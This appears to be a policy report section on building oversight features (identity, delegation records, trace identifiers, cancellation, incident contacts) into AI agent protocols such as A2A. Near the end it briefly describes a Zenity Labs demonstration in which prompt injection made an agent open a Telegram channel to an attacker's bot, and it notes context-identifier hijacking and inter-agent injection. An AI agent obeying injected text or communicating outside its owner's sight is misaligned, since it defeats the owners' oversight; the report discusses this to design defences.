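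Hood (2026) proposes a new agent protocol with several oversight features, including a command to suspend a session, support for outside monitoring and optional evidence about the software an agent runs. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2026) covers the use cases such a protocol would have to serve. In March, *AI Protocols* (Jennings, 2026) had listed "Human in the Loop" as one of four subjects for the IETF to take up.

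W3C's AI Agent Protocol Community Group met several times in autumn 2025 (W3C, *public-agentprotocol* mailing-list archive, 2025). Community groups can publish reports, but these are not W3C standards. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) finds less direct duplication between the two bodies than one might expect.

| Proposal | Hooks it bears on | Formal status |
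|---|---|---|
| Kasselman and colleagues | Identity, delegation, revocation signals | IETF working-group draft, not yet a standard |
| King and colleagues | Identity across organisations | Individual draft; the March version expired in September |
| Hood | Monitoring, suspension | Individual draft; the April version expired in October |
| Rosenberg and Jennings | Requirements for agent protocols | Individual draft |
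| IETF agentproto session | Shared context, cancellation across companies | Non-binding vote on forming a group |
| IETF AUDIT session | Audit records | Exploratory meeting |
| W3C community group | Agent communication | Discussion group outside the standards track |
| OpenID Foundation | Identity, narrowing permissions, revocation, monitoring | Reply to a government consultation |
| Lotfi and Karim | Identity, delegation, audit | Research paper |
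| Reid and colleagues | Identity, signed records, approval | Report for Australia's industry department |

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and each version expires after six months. A company that advertises compliance with one is following a proposal, not an IETF standard. When a working group adopts a draft, it agrees to work on the text, which may still change completely.

### Which hooks belong in the core

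At the Vienna session, one participant asked why building these functions into a protocol is better than managing them at each end. Another noted that none of the internet's established protocols, such as HTTP and the main email protocol, can pause and resume.

This is a sound objection to putting everything in the core. The insurer can monitor its own agent, or have a person approve the agent's decisions, without a standard. But it can't make the records company pass on a trace identifier or forward a stop order. The core should therefore include the features that work only if the next company cooperates, provided they are cheap enough for every company to implement. Five features qualify: the identity of the responsible company, the delegation record, the trace identifier, acknowledged cancellation and the incident contact.

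An optional extension is a poor way to disclose delegation, because a missing field doesn't show that no other agent took part. A core rule could require every agent to state that nobody else took part, name who did, or say that the name is withheld. The insurer could then keep its supplier's name from the hospital, but the hospital would still know that a supplier existed, and a regulator would know what to ask.

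*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) argues more broadly that developers must design safety together with capability, which the original internet's developers did not do. The paper is a survey, though, and doesn't test how core rules compare with extensions. Each core rule also needs a conformance test, since MCP's software kits missed mandatory clauses about as often as optional ones. A program that can test trace identifiers could also test delegation fields and cancellation, and could call the incident number.

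A trace identifier should be a plain label that gives its holder no access to anything, because it has to appear in many companies' logs. A participant in Vienna noted that A2A already has a context identifier, which looks usable for tracing. But Lotfi and Karim warn that any logged-in client that obtains a valid context identifier may be able to join the conversation, read its history or plant false information for later tasks.

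### A stricter profile for serious actions

The other five hooks suit a profile, which is a named set of extra requirements for one kind of use. For example, an agent that releases medical notes needs signed records, provenance and a declared purpose, but an agent that books lunch doesn't.

The standard should set oversight requirements according to the action an agent takes, such as releasing health data or making a payment above a set amount. Companies then couldn't avoid stricter requirements and save money by describing their products as low-risk. A single rule for everyone would also prevent this and would be simpler, but it would either burden an agent that orders lunch for little benefit or be too weak to be useful to hospitals.

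Two additions to A2A's core would make profiles work. One would let the hospital send a request that the insurer's agent must refuse if it can't apply the health profile. The other would require agents to pass the profile on with the request. Otherwise, the insurer could follow the profile and then hand the work to a records company that doesn't.

### Early or late mandates

There are good reasons to wait. In January the IETF was still "identifying the standards we need", according to the subtitle of its *Agentic AI communications* (2026). In February Booth and colleagues were asking which details an agent's identity must include, and whether those details should be permanent or change with each task. One participant in Vienna thought the authorisation information was very complicated and saw no proof that agents could pass it around safely. He suggested letting others build something that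 works and then filling the gaps. The show of hands gives his view some support, since 137 people were willing to write or review drafts but only 42 were willing to implement the result.

An early rule can become outdated when a protocol changes. If a regulator had ordered companies in 2025 to group their MCP logs by session identifier, the rule would have relied on an identifier that the July 2026 revision removed about a year later.

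But delay also has a downside, because each new adopter makes the rules harder to change, as happened with encryption on the web and on military drones. Few agents have public cards yet, so changing the rules now would disrupt little.

The standard should fix duties early and formats later. A duty such as "a stop order must reach every onward task, and each company must report the result" would still apply after a redesign of the protocol, but a rule about a particular field might not. The A2A project could announce the five core duties with its next major version, let agents only warn about missing information for a year, and then have them reject requests without it. Signature formats and purpose codes can wait until several companies have made independent versions work together.

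### Objections to mandatory hooks

Slower adoption is a drawback, because a hospital that waits a year for compliant agents also waits a year for any benefit they bring. In regulated industries, however, the OpenID Foundation reports that worries about identity and accountability are already slowing adoption, so mandatory oversight features could speed it up. The foundation develops identity standards, so it is hardly neutral. It also reports that identity teams get days, not months, to connect new agents, and teams under that pressure will look for ways around a new requirement.

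Free software kits could fill in most fields automatically for small developers, but they can't staff an incident line. The OpenID Foundation expects large organisations to run their own trust arrangements and smaller ones to buy them as a service. Small firms could share an incident line in the same way. But many firms would then depend on a few providers, as hospitals did on Change Healthcare.

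Surveillance is the most serious objection. A name and a trace identifier on every message would let a government or a large platform map who deals with whom, even without reading the contents. A fresh random trace identifier for each request prevents outsiders from linking one patient's requests through the identifier alone. The delegation record could name companies instead of people. A participant in Vienna suggested passing evidence of a trusted intent across a boundary without necessarily revealing the requester's identity. The records company would then know that a legitimate payment decision prompted the request, but not which hospital or clerk started it. The insurer would keep the names for an investigator with a legal right to them. None of this protects people from a government that can compel every company to hand over its records, which is a reason to keep the core short and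 limit retention periods.

Finally, strict rules could push agents onto private integrations, websites or chat services that lack oversight hooks. Suppose companies voluntarily use the hooks for 30% of risky exchanges, and a mandate would cover every exchange that stayed on the protocol. The mandate would leave overseers worse off only if more than 70% of risky exchanges moved elsewhere. That seems unlikely for hospitals and insurers, which need to reach one another, but quite possible for fraudsters.

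An agent can also start communicating outside the standard without its owner's decision. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used prompt injection to make an agent open a new chat connection over Telegram, where it received messages from the attacker's bot. No clause in A2A can prevent this, so the owner has to restrict which services the agent can reach.

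### The evidence for each hook

| Rank | Hook | Best evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verifiable identity | Signed messages cut injections between agents from 31% to 2.8% in one test | Agents and both precedents |
| 2 | Narrowed permissions | Role limits blocked every observed attempt to use a forbidden tool | Agents in a single team |
| 3 | Event records | Fuller logs raised accuracy in finding the faulty step from 17% to 30% | Agents, though not for signing |
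| 4 | Trace identifier | Engineers use it routinely inside companies | Ordinary software |
| 5 | Data provenance | Checking how agents used information improved fault-finding by a few points | Agents, with modest results |
| 6 | Approval states | Experienced users interrupt agents more often, but repeated requests tire reviewers | Agents and people, with mixed results |
| 7 | Acknowledged cancellation | Lost medical orders harmed patients in Spokane | Analogy alone |
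| 8 | Monitoring status | The Gettysburg's new shift didn't know that identification had failed | Analogy alone |
| 9 | Declared purpose | Health networks face allegations of false treatment claims | Analogy alone |
| 10 | Incident contact | A radar crew that knew the Black Hawks were friendly didn't warn the F-15 pilots | Analogy alone |

The evidence for even the top features on this list is weaker than it looks, because the experiments used agents inside one system. A participant in Vienna said that passing trace identifiers along works in closed environments but not in open ones, where they matter most for A2A.

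Priority also depends on each feature's drawbacks. An incident contact has the least evidence behind it, but if it proves useless, little is lost beyond staff time, so it still belongs in the core. A declared purpose exposes private information and is easy to fake, so it is worth requiring only where the data holder can check it.

A trial could replace much of the argument from analogy with direct evidence. Five organisations could run a few hundred invented scan requests through A2A, half with the core hooks and half without. The organisers would plant faults at random points and send stop orders at random times. An outside investigator would then try to identify the company at fault. The case for making the hooks mandatory would be much weaker if they didn't make the investigator faster or more accurate, or if they didn't help stop orders reach the last company more often.
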